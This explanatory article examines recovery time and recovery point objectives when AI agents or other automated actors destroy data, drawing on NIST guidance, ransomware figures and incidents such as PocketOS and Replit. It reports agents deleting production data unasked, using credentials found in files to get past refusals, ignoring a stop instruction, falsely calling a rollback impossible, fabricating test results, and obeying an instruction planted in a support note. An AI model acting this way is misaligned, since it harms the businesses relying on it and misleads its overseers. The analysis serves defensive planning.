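# Recovery time objectives when mistakes happen at machine speed

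## What recovery objectives are and what they assume

A recovery objective is a target that an organisation sets in advance for recovering from a failure of its computer systems. Two are in general use. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest time a service may stay down after a failure. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the maximum amount of recent data, measured in time, that the organisation may lose. Together, these targets largely determine how often the organisation copies its data, where it keeps the copies and how much spare equipment it pays for.

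Managers of computer centres began planning for disasters in the 1970s, when most computers were mainframes that ran jobs in batches and a few hours of downtime mattered less than they do now. They planned for failures that people could notice and stop. Automated systems can make mistakes at machine speed, meaning faster than a person can notice and intervene. A trading program can place thousands of wrong orders before anyone looks at a screen. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as commands, databases and payment systems, and one deleted company data at the software firm PocketOS within seconds.

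### How organisations set the targets

The usual reference for the definitions is the *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for government agencies. It pairs the RTO with a third figure, the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD), which is the longest total time that the owner of a business process will accept the process being down. The MTD applies to a process, such as taking orders or paying staff, while the RTO applies to a system that the process depends on, such as a database server. The RTO must normally be shorter than the MTD because staff may have to reprocess interrupted work after the server is running again, and that time also counts towards the MTD.

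The RPO is the point in time before the failure to which the organisation can recover its data, given the most recent backup. It is not part of the MTD. Recovery time and data loss can vary independently, so a system can be back in ten minutes with a week of data missing.

Planners set these figures with a business impact analysis (BIA). NIST divides it into three steps: identify the business processes and how long the organisation can do without each, identify the resources needed to resume them, and rank those resources for recovery. In NIST's example, which uses notional figures, an agency can go 72 hours without processing invoices and 30 hours without preparing reports, and the RTOs for its servers and desktop computers range from 12 to 36 hours. Some deadlines come from outside the organisation. US agencies must have their essential functions running within 12 hours, and operators of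 financial infrastructure follow a two-hour resumption rule.

For example, a small online shop might use its computers to take orders, print packing slips and send a newsletter, with only the orders being urgent. The owner estimates that the shop can go four hours without taking orders before customers leave for good, so the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) is four hours. Staff would have to rebuild lost orders by hand from payment receipts and could rebuild at most an hour's worth, so the recovery point objective (RPO) is one hour. Rebuilding them would take about an hour of the four, so the order database has to be running again within three hours, which is its recovery time objective (RTO). The owner then lists what a recovery needs (the database, the web server, the link to the payment company and somebody who knows how to run a restore) and puts the database first.

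Recovery objectives also depend on cost. NIST plots two curves against the length of the disruption. The cost of being down rises with time, while the cost of the recovery equipment falls as planners allow themselves longer to recover, from an expensive mirrored system to cheap tape backup. NIST puts the optimum where the curves cross, which is a rule of thumb. If $D(t)$ is the cost of a disruption of length $t$ and $R(t)$ is the cost of being able to recover in that time, the total $D(t) + R(t)$ is normally smallest where $D'(t) = -R'(t)$, which need not be where the curves cross. More importantly, the length of the disruption is the only variable, so the calculation doesn't account for what caused the failure.

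### The copies behind an RPO

An organisation's ability to meet an RPO depends on the copies of data it keeps. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a NIST draft (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), describes several kinds. A backup is a periodic copy of production data on other devices, some of which may be offline. A snapshot is a copy of a system's data at one moment. To save space, it usually holds only what has changed relative to a base copy, and it is often useless if the base is lost. Replication writes the same data to at least two locations, either at once or after a delay. It protects against the loss of one location but not against a mistaken deletion, which is replicated like any other change. To recover from such a mistake, an organisation needs to roll the system back to an earlier state, which requires a copy from before the mistake.

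The RPO sets the maximum time between copies. In Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, a business that can lose no more than five minutes of committed data needs a snapshot at least every five minutes. The shop needs one every hour. Continuous data protection (CDP) records every change as it happens, which reduces the interval to almost zero.

### Six moments in one incident

RTO and RPO each cover one part of an incident, and a timeline of the whole incident helps show how they fit together. Suppose the shop takes snapshots on the hour, and one afternoon a faulty clean-up script starts deleting live orders.

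| Moment | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Last good copy | 13:00, the last snapshot before the script goes wrong |
| First wrong action | 13:40, the script deletes a live order |
| Notice | 14:10, a customer rings about a missing order |
| Stop | 14:20, staff cut off the script and close the shop |
| Start of restoring | 14:45, once they have worked out which snapshot to trust |
| Service back | 16:30 |

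The shop is down from 14:20 to 16:30, two hours and ten minutes, so it meets its RTO but misses its RPO. The 14:00 snapshot already lacks some of the orders that the script deleted, so the staff restore the one from 13:00. They lose every order placed between 13:00 and 14:20 unless they can recover the good ones from the damaged data. That is eighty minutes of orders against a limit of sixty, even though every snapshot ran on schedule. If the disk had failed at 13:40 instead, they would have lost forty minutes of orders.

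When a disk fails, the first wrong action and the stop happen at the same moment, and the failure is noticed almost at once, so the standard definitions can leave these events out. With the script, they happen at different times. The time to stop runs from the first wrong action until the actor can take no more, and it includes the time to notice. In the shop it was forty minutes, and neither the RTO nor the RPO limits it.

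The shop was also open during those forty minutes. An RTO counts the time a system is unavailable, and a service can be available while it destroys its own records, so the clock had not started. NIST has agencies rate each system on confidentiality, integrity (whether the data are safe from improper change) and availability (whether people can reach the data), and agencies base the contingency strategy on the availability rating.

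### What the targets take for granted

NIST does not set out the conditions under which an RTO and an RPO do their job, but four follow from the way the definitions work:

- The failure is a single event.
- Damage stops growing once someone notices it.
- The cause does not touch the backups.
- Someone knows when the failure began.

Measuring data loss backward from a disruption makes sense if there is one disruption, with a good state before it and a bad state after. If a program makes forty wrong changes among a day's worth of correct ones, no single moment separates the good state from the bad. Restoring the state from before the first wrong change also discards the correct changes made after it.

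The order of work in NIST's plan reflects an expectation that damage stops once someone notices it. The plan has three phases: activation and notification, recovery, and reconstitution, in which staff test the restored system before returning it to normal use. A senior official, such as the chief information officer, has the final authority to activate the plan. NIST also lists up to fifteen teams that may take part, including database recovery, legal affairs, media relations and procurement. This process is sensible if the server room has already burned, because another half hour of phone calls adds half an hour of downtime but destroys nothing more. If the cause is still active, more data is lost during that half hour. A separate document, the cyber incident response plan, covers stopping a live attacker.

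NIST relies heavily on distance to protect backups. Its first criterion for an offsite store is how far away it is and how likely the same disaster is to affect both places. Distance protects against fire and flood but does little against an actor whose password works at both sites.

Staff need to know when the failure began so they can restore a copy that predates the damage without discarding more good work than necessary. How long damage can go unnoticed also affects how long copies should be kept. An organisation that keeps hourly snapshots for 48 hours, a retention period that Chandramouli and Hibbard use as an example, has no clean hourly copy left if damage goes unnoticed for three days.

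### Fire, disk failure and ransomware

Fire comes close to meeting all four conditions. It is one event, and an alarm gives the time. It keeps burning after the alarm, but firefighters can put it out, and the building and its surroundings limit how far it can spread. Whether it reaches the backups depends on where the organisation keeps them.

In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon took down 96 South Korean government systems. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of them had backups, but G-Drive, a government storage system, did not and permanently lost 858 terabytes. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, drawing on data from a lawmaker's office, reports that none of the 96 systems had server disaster recovery in place, and disputes the official claim that more than 60% had daily backups.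 The two reports may be partly compatible, since an organisation can hold a copy of its data (which serves the RPO) without having standby servers ready to run it (which a short RTO requires). On either account the problem was poor preparation, since offsite copies and standby servers are the usual remedies for a fire and would have worked here.

Disk failure fits these assumptions even better. The disk stops working, errors appear at a known minute, the loss cannot exceed what the disk held, and the backups are on other devices. Corruption that alters data without raising any error, which Chandramouli and Hibbard include among the risks to storage, fits less well. Nobody knows when it began, and each new backup may contain the bad data.

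Ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's data so that attackers can demand payment for the key, fits these assumptions badly. The encryption may come in one burst, but a longer intrusion usually precedes it, and the attackers use that time to go after the backups. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the security firm's investigations during 2025, describes ransomware groups mapping where a victim stores its backups and then systematically deleting them, which Mandiant calls recovery denial. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, advises companies to separate their backups from the main corporate login system and keep them on storage that nobody can alter. Attackers can also use a slower method, interfering with the backup process itself, as Chandramouli and Hibbard describe, and returning to destroy the primary data once every usable copy is too old to help.

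It is also hard to determine when the failure began. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed. Organisations that found the intruder themselves took about nine days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and those that learned of it from outsiders took 25. These figures cover spies as well as extortionists, and an intruder may arrive before damaging any data. Still, such delays make it difficult to identify a copy that is certainly clean. In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers, by which time the damage may well have stopped growing only because they had finished.

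Most organisations hit by ransomware take longer to recover than an RTO measured in hours allows. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 technology and security leaders whose organisations had been hit in the previous year, and found that only 16% had fully recovered in less than a day. The share reached 55% within a week, and 3% needed three to six months. Victims who lost access to their data probably took longer, because these figures include the 41% of attacks that defenders stopped before any encryption. Backups still helped. Of the organisations with encrypted data, 66% restored from backups and 48% paid the ransom, with some doing both.

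Ransomware already strains three of the four assumptions, and security teams have spent years adapting to it. But a ransomware gang has to break in, obtain credentials with enough authority and find the backups, and each step takes time and may set off an alarm. An AI agent or a trading program starts with access, because the organisation has issued its credentials. In the logs, its wrong actions can look much like its right ones. Its reach, meaning everything its permissions allow it to change or destroy, may include the backups, and it can carry on at machine speed while people are still working out what is happening. Which of the four assumptions fail when an automated actor with valid permissions causes the damage and keeps acting?

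## Cases in which AI agents destroyed data

The assumption about backups fails most often. In the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, an AI agent did most of its damage in one burst at a known time, and recovery depended on whether a copy of the data existed where the agent could not alter or delete it. The other three assumptions fail mainly when an agent makes many small mistakes and nobody can tell when they began.

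### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live production database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account on X the next day. Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account a few days later, making this a rare case in which both sides have described what happened.

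Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a routine job that went wrong. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this, it used an API token it found in an unrelated file. An API token is a key that lets a program give instructions to another company's service, in this case Railway. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database,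 which was stored on that volume.

The backups disappeared as well, because Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. The company warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which would be a good response to most failures, but the deletion had already finished. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS went back into service on the three-month-old copy while Crane helped its customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up during the missing months were absent from the restored database, but Stripe, the payment company, still had their accounts and went on billing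 them. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix.

When Crane wrote his post, 30 hours after the deletion, his customers were already working on the old copy, but Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. The service was therefore down for less than 30 hours, while the recent data was missing for longer. In terms of recovery objectives, PocketOS had some hours of downtime and, for the time being, a data loss of three months. Some accounts describe a 30-hour outage, including the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident-monitor entry whose summary is labelled "AI generated", but Crane's post doesn't support that description.

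The data came back on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restoration took 30 minutes once the two men were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery as apparently complete. Most of the other two days went on finding out that a copy existed and reaching someone who could use it. A recovery time estimated only from the speed of the restore would have been too low by a factor of nearly a hundred.

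Railway gives a different account of what happened to the backups. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the interface. Railway also keeps offsite disaster backups, regardless of the customer's settings, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. Abdelwahab does not say which copy the restored data came from. Either way, it was a copy that PocketOS could not see and its token had not erased.

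The two accounts also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the broadest kind was the easiest to create. Abdelwahab adds that Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, while its API carried them out immediately. Railway has since closed this gap, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026).

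### Shorter cases from 2025 and 2026

The table lists PocketOS and five other cases by date. It includes the television case because newspapers blamed an AI agent, though the broadcaster denies that one was responsible.

| Case | What was lost | How fast | What ended it | What came back, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database covering over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Unclear | Unclear | The data, through a rollback, by 18 July |
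| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Database, network, servers and snapshots | One command, about an hour after work began | The command finished | The database, after 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Production database, apparently with its backups | 9 seconds | The request finished | A three-month-old copy first, then apparently everything after about two days |
| Claude Opus 5 and Supabase, July 2026 | All 22 tables of a personal project | About 10 minutes | The agent stopped and reported the damage | Part of the data, from backups and other sources |
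| Claude Code, September 2026 | 48,218 files | 103 seconds | Unclear | Unclear |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Finished edit of a television series | Unclear | Unclear | Raw footage survived; the new edit pushes the launch into 2027 |

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of the development platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change production systems. The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked. Vanlightly, an engineer who wrote about the case, notes that Lemkin got his data back by going against the agent's advice.

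*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), gives a timed account of the evening of 26 February 2026. Grigorev owns DataTalks.Club, which runs online data engineering courses. He was deploying a new website with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. His agent, Claude Code, had recommended keeping the site separate from the course platform, but he had overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

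Terraform records what it has built in a state file, which Grigorev had left on an old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to build duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, cancelled the run and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old state file across. The agent loaded that file, which described the real production system, and then proposed to finish the clean-up with Terraform's destroy command because that would be simpler. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it proceed. The command removed the whole platform, including two and a half years of student submissions and the automated snapshots. Fortune (2026) reasonably traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but Grigorev also blames himself for delegating the commands.

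Grigorev noticed at about 23:00 that the site was down. He paid for a higher support tier at Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose staff found a snapshot that his own console did not show. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table. The nightly snapshot had run at 02:00, so if that was the copy AWS found, it was about 21 hours old when he noticed the outage, though Grigorev writes that everything was restored.

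Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes a smaller case from July 2026, retelling a developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a live database hosted on Supabase and allowed it to run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of the database's structure. The comparison needs a scratch database, which Prisma empties first, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from outdated files that lacked two of them, so those two were not recreated even as empty tables. A few minutes later, in the middle of routine progress reports, the agent said that it had to stop and check for damage, and then that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered part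 of the content from backups and other sources and had to rebuild the site.

The evidence for the September 2026 case is weaker. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Its source is a Reddit post by one anonymous developer, which has since disappeared. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, also reports the agent's apology.

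The television case may not belong in this list, because the AI agent's role is disputed. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) relays a report from the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, whose unnamed sources said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server. The agent allegedly wiped the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige* a few weeks before its premiere on 22 November. Outlets repeated the claim with varying caution. Tom's Hardware put the agent in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, while Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) called the AI claims disputed and put the loss at hundreds of days of work.

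Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that days later the broadcaster, TV4, gave a different explanation. Its investigation found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. Neither version comes from an independent party, but TV4's is attributed to a named executive, unlike *Aftonbladet*'s. Whoever deleted the edit, the team can rebuild it because the raw footage survived, but they have to repeat months of editing.

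### One destructive call or many small mistakes

In the PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and Supabase cases, a single command did nearly all the damage. Prisma, which makes the tool in the Supabase case, describes another case in which an agent was asked to add one field to a database and 87 tables were deleted. A settings file pointed at the production database, and the tool did not check for this. Prisma also admits that its own warnings made matters worse, because the error text for a blocked command named the option that overrides the block, and agents tend to follow instructions in error messages.

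In each of these cases, data was lost because the agent treated a production system as disposable. It mistook the system for a staging volume at PocketOS, a set of duplicates at DataTalks.Club, and a scratch database at Supabase. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a similar explanation for Lemkin's loss, writing that an agent in development had deleted production data. It isn't clear that a more careful instruction would have helped, since the agent was already wrong about which system it was working on. Crane's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them, and it ran one anyway.

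When an agent destroys data in a single call, three of the four assumptions from the previous section hold reasonably well. There is one event, the logs record its time, and the damage has stopped growing by the time anyone looks. The time to stop is very short, but only because the agent has already finished. The loss depends on what the agent could access and whether that included the backups.

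A run of small wrong actions is harder to recover from than a single one, and the public evidence for it is weaker. The first hour at DataTalks.Club is the clearest example. The agent built duplicates, deleted some of them one at a time, replaced one state file with another, and then ran the command that destroyed everything. Grigorev was watching and had already stopped it once, but he did not stop it again because the later steps looked like a sensible clean-up. In the Replit case, the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists fabricated test results and fake data along with the deletion. Invented records in a live system are worse than missing ones in one respect, because they get copied into the backups, as silently corrupted data does.

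An agent may also continue to do damage after someone notices the mistake. Crane's post cites a Cursor incident from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of the Cursor team publicly attributed this to a critical bug. Abdelwahab claims more broadly that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to repair it. He offers no data for this, and the Supabase agent stopped and reported instead. When an agent does keep going, the failure is a series of events, and its starting time is uncertain.

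How long a deletion runs matters more than how many commands the agent issues. The 48,218 files disappeared at an average of about 468 a second. The agent may have issued one command that worked through a whole folder or thousands of separate ones, but either way, a person who interrupted it halfway, less than a minute in, would have saved roughly half the files. At PocketOS, an interruption would have saved nothing because Railway had only one request to carry out.

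Slow damage is probably more common than these cases suggest. A company usually notices a deleted database within minutes, because its website stops working. But a few hundred wrong edits among thousands of correct ones can pass for normal work, so they may never be noticed or reported.

### Limits of the incident record

Most of these cases became public because the person who lost the data chose to report it, and that person may be mistaken about what happened. In May 2026, danniel-porto reported on Railway's support forum, in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, that Railway's own assistant had erased a volume and created an empty one in its place. An automated reply pointed out that the user's screenshots marked both changes as discarded, meaning that Railway had never applied them. If the reply is right, no data was lost. Another customer, johanstivenrengifo, described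 almost the same thing in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*. That customer said the lost disk held about 400 megabytes of backups, and marked the thread as solved without a public answer. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether data was lost in either case.

The agents' own explanations add little reliable information. When Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, which many headlines called a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, and that agents can tell users what they seem to want to hear. An angry user who asks for an admission of guilt is likely to get one. The commands in the logs are better evidence of what happened. An agent's statements about what is recoverable are also unreliable, as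 Lemkin found.

The well-known cases may also make recovery look more likely than it is. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same kind of API request and asked whether any copy survived. In the thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. It is unclear whether an agent was responsible or whether the customer eventually recovered anything. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views by Leib's count, and Railway's chief executive intervened personally. That attention may explain the PocketOS recovery, or the two cases may have differed technically. A company without a large audience should not plan on the same outcome. Published cases are also biased in the other direction, because a developer who restores a deleted table in five minutes has little reason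 to write about it.

Nobody knows how often AI agents destroy data. The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products for controlling what AI agents do with data, so the count is best treated as a vendor's compilation, and it depends on what Cyera accepted as a case. Even if all 188 cases are sound, calculating a rate requires the total number of agent runs, which is unknown. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if there were a million runs, or one in 5.3 million if there were a billion. The number of unreported losses is also unknown.

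For the same reason, we can't tell from these cases whether agents are getting safer. Reports have kept coming. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes the loss of a year of lecture notes. But many more people were using agents in 2026 than in 2025, so reports could keep coming even if the rate of accidents were falling. A fair comparison would also need to include accidental deletions by people, who were deleting production databases long before agents could. Databases of AI incidents do not count those deletions.

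## How loss depends on the time to notice, stop and restore

Whether an interruption saves anything, as it could have in the September 2026 file deletion but not at PocketOS, depends on how fast the actor works, how much it can reach and how long it runs. An actor that has gone wrong keeps going until somebody stops it or until it has nothing left to damage. If it takes $r$ wrong actions a second, can reach $B$ things and has a time to stop of $T$ seconds, the number of wrong actions is the smaller of two figures:

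$$\min(B,\ r \times T)$$

The total loss from the incident is then roughly

$$\text{Loss} = q \times h \times \min(B,\ r \times T) + c \times R + v \times P$$

The first term is the lasting damage done before the stop, $c \times R$ is the cost of the outage, and $v \times P$ is the value of the data missing from the restored copy.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the worked case below |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ | Reach, counted in actions | 100,000 customer records |
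| $r$ | Wrong actions per second | 400 |
| $T$ | Time to stop | 600 seconds |
| $h$ | Harm per wrong action | One overwritten record |
| $q$ | Share of that harm that nobody can undo | Left open |
| $c$ | Cost of an hour of outage | 2,400 orders |
| $R$ | Restoring time, during which the service is down | 4 hours |
| $v$ | Value of an hour's data | 2,400 orders |
| $P$ | Stretch of data lost | Up to 6 hours |

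The RTO is a ceiling on $R$ and the RPO is a ceiling on $P$. Neither limits $B$, $r$ or $T$.

The terms overlap a little. In the online shop's incident, the forty minutes before the stop also counted towards the lost data, so a longer $T$ lengthened $P$. When $T$ is a few minutes and the snapshots are hours apart, the overlap is small enough to ignore.

The formula also leaves out how often incidents happen. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) accounts for this in a related model, which multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius". The blast radius corresponds roughly to $\min(B,\ r \times T)$.

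$T$ is easy to underestimate because whoever notices the problem still has to decide what to do, find the right control and wait for the stop to take effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, has one category for stops that did not take effect on a running process and another for actions that piled up while people were trying to stop the agent. Documentation may not help much in estimating $T$. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI agents, cites a review of thirty deployed systems whose developers disclosed almost nothing about stop features. A firm will probably have to measure its own $T$ in a drill.

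### A worked case

Suppose a firm asks an agent to tidy the postcodes in its customer database, and the agent writes wrong values into every record it edits. The database holds 100,000 records, and the agent overwrites 400 a second. An alert arrives after two minutes, and an engineer stops the agent eight minutes later. The rate is invented but realistic, since the deletion reported in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* ran at about 470 files a second.

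The agent can overwrite 240,000 records in ten minutes, so it gets through all 100,000 in 250 seconds. The alert comes when it has overwritten 48,000, and it overwrites the remaining 52,000 in the next 130 seconds. The engineer stops the agent almost six minutes after it has finished.

Hiring more on-call staff to cut the firm's whole response from ten minutes to five would save no records, because the agent would still finish 50 seconds before the stop. A cap of 1,000 records per task would have halted the agent after 2.5 seconds. Such a cap is a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit, even if nobody is watching.

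The firm also has to restore its database. At 40 orders a minute, it loses 9,600 orders during a four-hour restore. If it takes a snapshot every six hours and the agent starts just before the next one is due, it loses another 14,400 by going back to the last snapshot. Halving the restore time would save 4,800 orders, and hourly snapshots would cut the 14,400 to 2,400, but neither would reduce the number of overwritten records, which would stay at 100,000.

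The snapshot may well restore the old postcodes, in which case $q$ is low and the firm's main loss is in orders. It can't recall parcels that the warehouse has already sent to the wrong addresses. The cap would probably save orders as well as records, because with 1,000 damaged records staff could copy the old values back from the snapshot one by one and leave the shop open. With 100,000, they would probably have to roll back the whole database.

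### When a faster response saves nothing

As long as $r \times T$ is smaller than $B$, every extra second before the stop adds $q \times h \times r$ to the loss. Once $r \times T$ reaches $B$, the minimum stays at $B$ and further seconds add nothing to the first term. The change happens where $r \times T = B$, which gives a threshold of

$$T = \frac{B}{r}$$

A firm that shortens its time to stop from $T_1$ to $T_2$ saves

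$$q \times h \times \left[\min(B,\ r \times T_1) - \min(B,\ r \times T_2)\right]$$

If both times are above $B/r$, both minimums equal $B$ and the saving is zero. In the worked case this threshold is 250 seconds, so the firm has to cut its ten-minute response by more than 350 seconds to save any records. Cutting it to four minutes would save 4,000 records, and each further second would save another 400.

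By the same arithmetic, planners did not need a limit on $T$ when people made the mistakes. A clerk who edits a record every ten seconds and gets every one wrong would need more than eleven days of non-stop work to spoil all 100,000. A manager who notices after an hour has 360 bad records to deal with. A faster response always reduces the clerk's damage, and a cap of 1,000 records would make no difference in that hour. With the agent, the cap does make a difference, and a faster response does not always help.

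In Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025, the threshold was a matter of seconds. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's incident report. A policy change with blank fields spread to every region within seconds and crashed the software that checks incoming requests. Engineers were triaging the problem within two minutes, had found the cause within ten and had finished rolling out a kill switch, a control that cuts something off at once, within forty. The bad data had reached every region before any of them could act, but their speed still limited the loss, because a slower team would have left the service down for longer. Full recovery in one of the largest regions took up to about two hours and forty minutes.

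So "saves nothing" applies only to the number of wrong actions, and a quick response can still be worth paying for. It may also come within the undo window, while somebody can still reverse the action. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, note that the database ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default. An engineer can therefore bring the table back within seven minutes but not after ten, even though it disappeared at once in both cases. Speed doesn't always help in this way. When Kaya and colleagues ran scripted mistakes on four other databases, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, they could recover the same share after ten minutes as immediately.

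Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in their own names, prove that no amount of detection can replace prevention against irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. In the loss model, that assumption fits a single destructive call, or any run of actions that ends before someone can intervene. But if an agent sends wrong refunds one at a time and a monitor stops it after fifty, detection has prevented the rest, even if none of the fifty can be recovered. The result therefore holds when $T$ is above $B/r$ and is too pessimistic when $T$ is below it. The paper is preliminary, and Nagaraj and Lee call its numbers illustrative.

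### A limit on loss before the stop

A firm could reduce its RTO and RPO to zero and still lose $q \times h \times \min(B,\ r \times T)$. It therefore also needs a limit on the damage it will accept before the stop. It can set this limit in the same business impact analysis it uses to set the RTO and RPO. For example, if staff can check and repair 1,000 customer records in a day, and the firm can tolerate a day of repairs, 1,000 records is a reasonable limit.

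The firm can meet it by capping the agent's reach at 1,000 records, or by slowing the agent down until people are fast enough to stop it in time. With a time to stop of ten minutes, the agent would have to stay below 1.7 records a second, and a correct update of the whole table would then take almost 17 hours instead of about four minutes. A cap keeps the agent fast, but somebody or something has to lift it a hundred times before the job is complete. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes this trade-off for nested limits such as sandboxes, rate limits and budget caps, which bound the worst damage but also reduce what the agent can do. The difficulty is finding the tightest limit under which the agent can still finish its task.

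The limit should be on how many things an agent can change, since blocking particular commands may not reduce that number. Kaya and colleagues gave small open-weight models ordinary tasks with hidden hazards in a made-up shop, using nine kinds of database. The agents used either the login from each vendor's quickstart guide or a restricted one. On Valkey, a database that stores data under simple keys, the restricted login cut the number of trials that lost original records from 48 of 432 to none. Nearly all of those losses had come from commands that empty an entire database, which the restricted login did not allow.

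On PostgreSQL the figure was 21 of 432 with either login. The restricted login blocked the commands for dropping or emptying a table but still allowed row deletions. In a task about freeing disk space, the database refused the bulk command in 6 of 36 trials, and the agent then deleted rows from the same table instead. About half of the PostgreSQL losses happened because some agents followed an instruction planted in a customer support note. The rates are rough because the models were small, the researchers chose this measure after seeing the first results, and each database had only about a dozen independent tasks. Still, blocking one command doesn't reduce $B$ if the agent can delete every row with another single statement.

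$B$ can also grow during an incident. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents with the restricted login found it in 106 trials and used it in 24, mostly to make a change that the user had requested and the database had refused. PocketOS's agent similarly used a token it found in an unrelated file. A firm that calculates $B$ from the permissions it meant to grant will underestimate it if the agent can find stronger credentials.

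### Speed and permission

People also delete databases in seconds, so machine speed may not be the problem. GitLab, a service for storing and managing software code, lost most of a production database in January 2017 with no AI involved. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the company's standby server had fallen behind the main one, and an engineer was trying to rebuild it. At about 23:30, the engineer meant to wipe the standby's data directory but ran the command on the main server.

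The GitLab engineer stopped the deletion command a second or two after noticing the mistake, and a person could hardly have reacted faster. By then only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes (1.5%) remained, according to GitLab (2017), the company's first report of the incident.

Much of the harm came from the restore. GitLab's daily backups had been failing because the backup program was the wrong version for the database, and nobody knew because the mail system rejected the error messages. The company restored from a snapshot that an engineer had taken by hand six hours earlier for unrelated testing. Copying the data took around 18 hours because the disks were slow. GitLab lost the database changes made between 17:20 and 23:30, which it estimated included at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts. Without the snapshot, it would have lost almost 24 hours of changes.

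The GitLab case weakens the argument from speed. A delete command runs as fast as the disk allows, whether a person or an agent issued it, so for a single destructive command $r$ depends on the machine that runs it. An agent is faster than a person only between commands, when a person would stop to read, think or ask a colleague.

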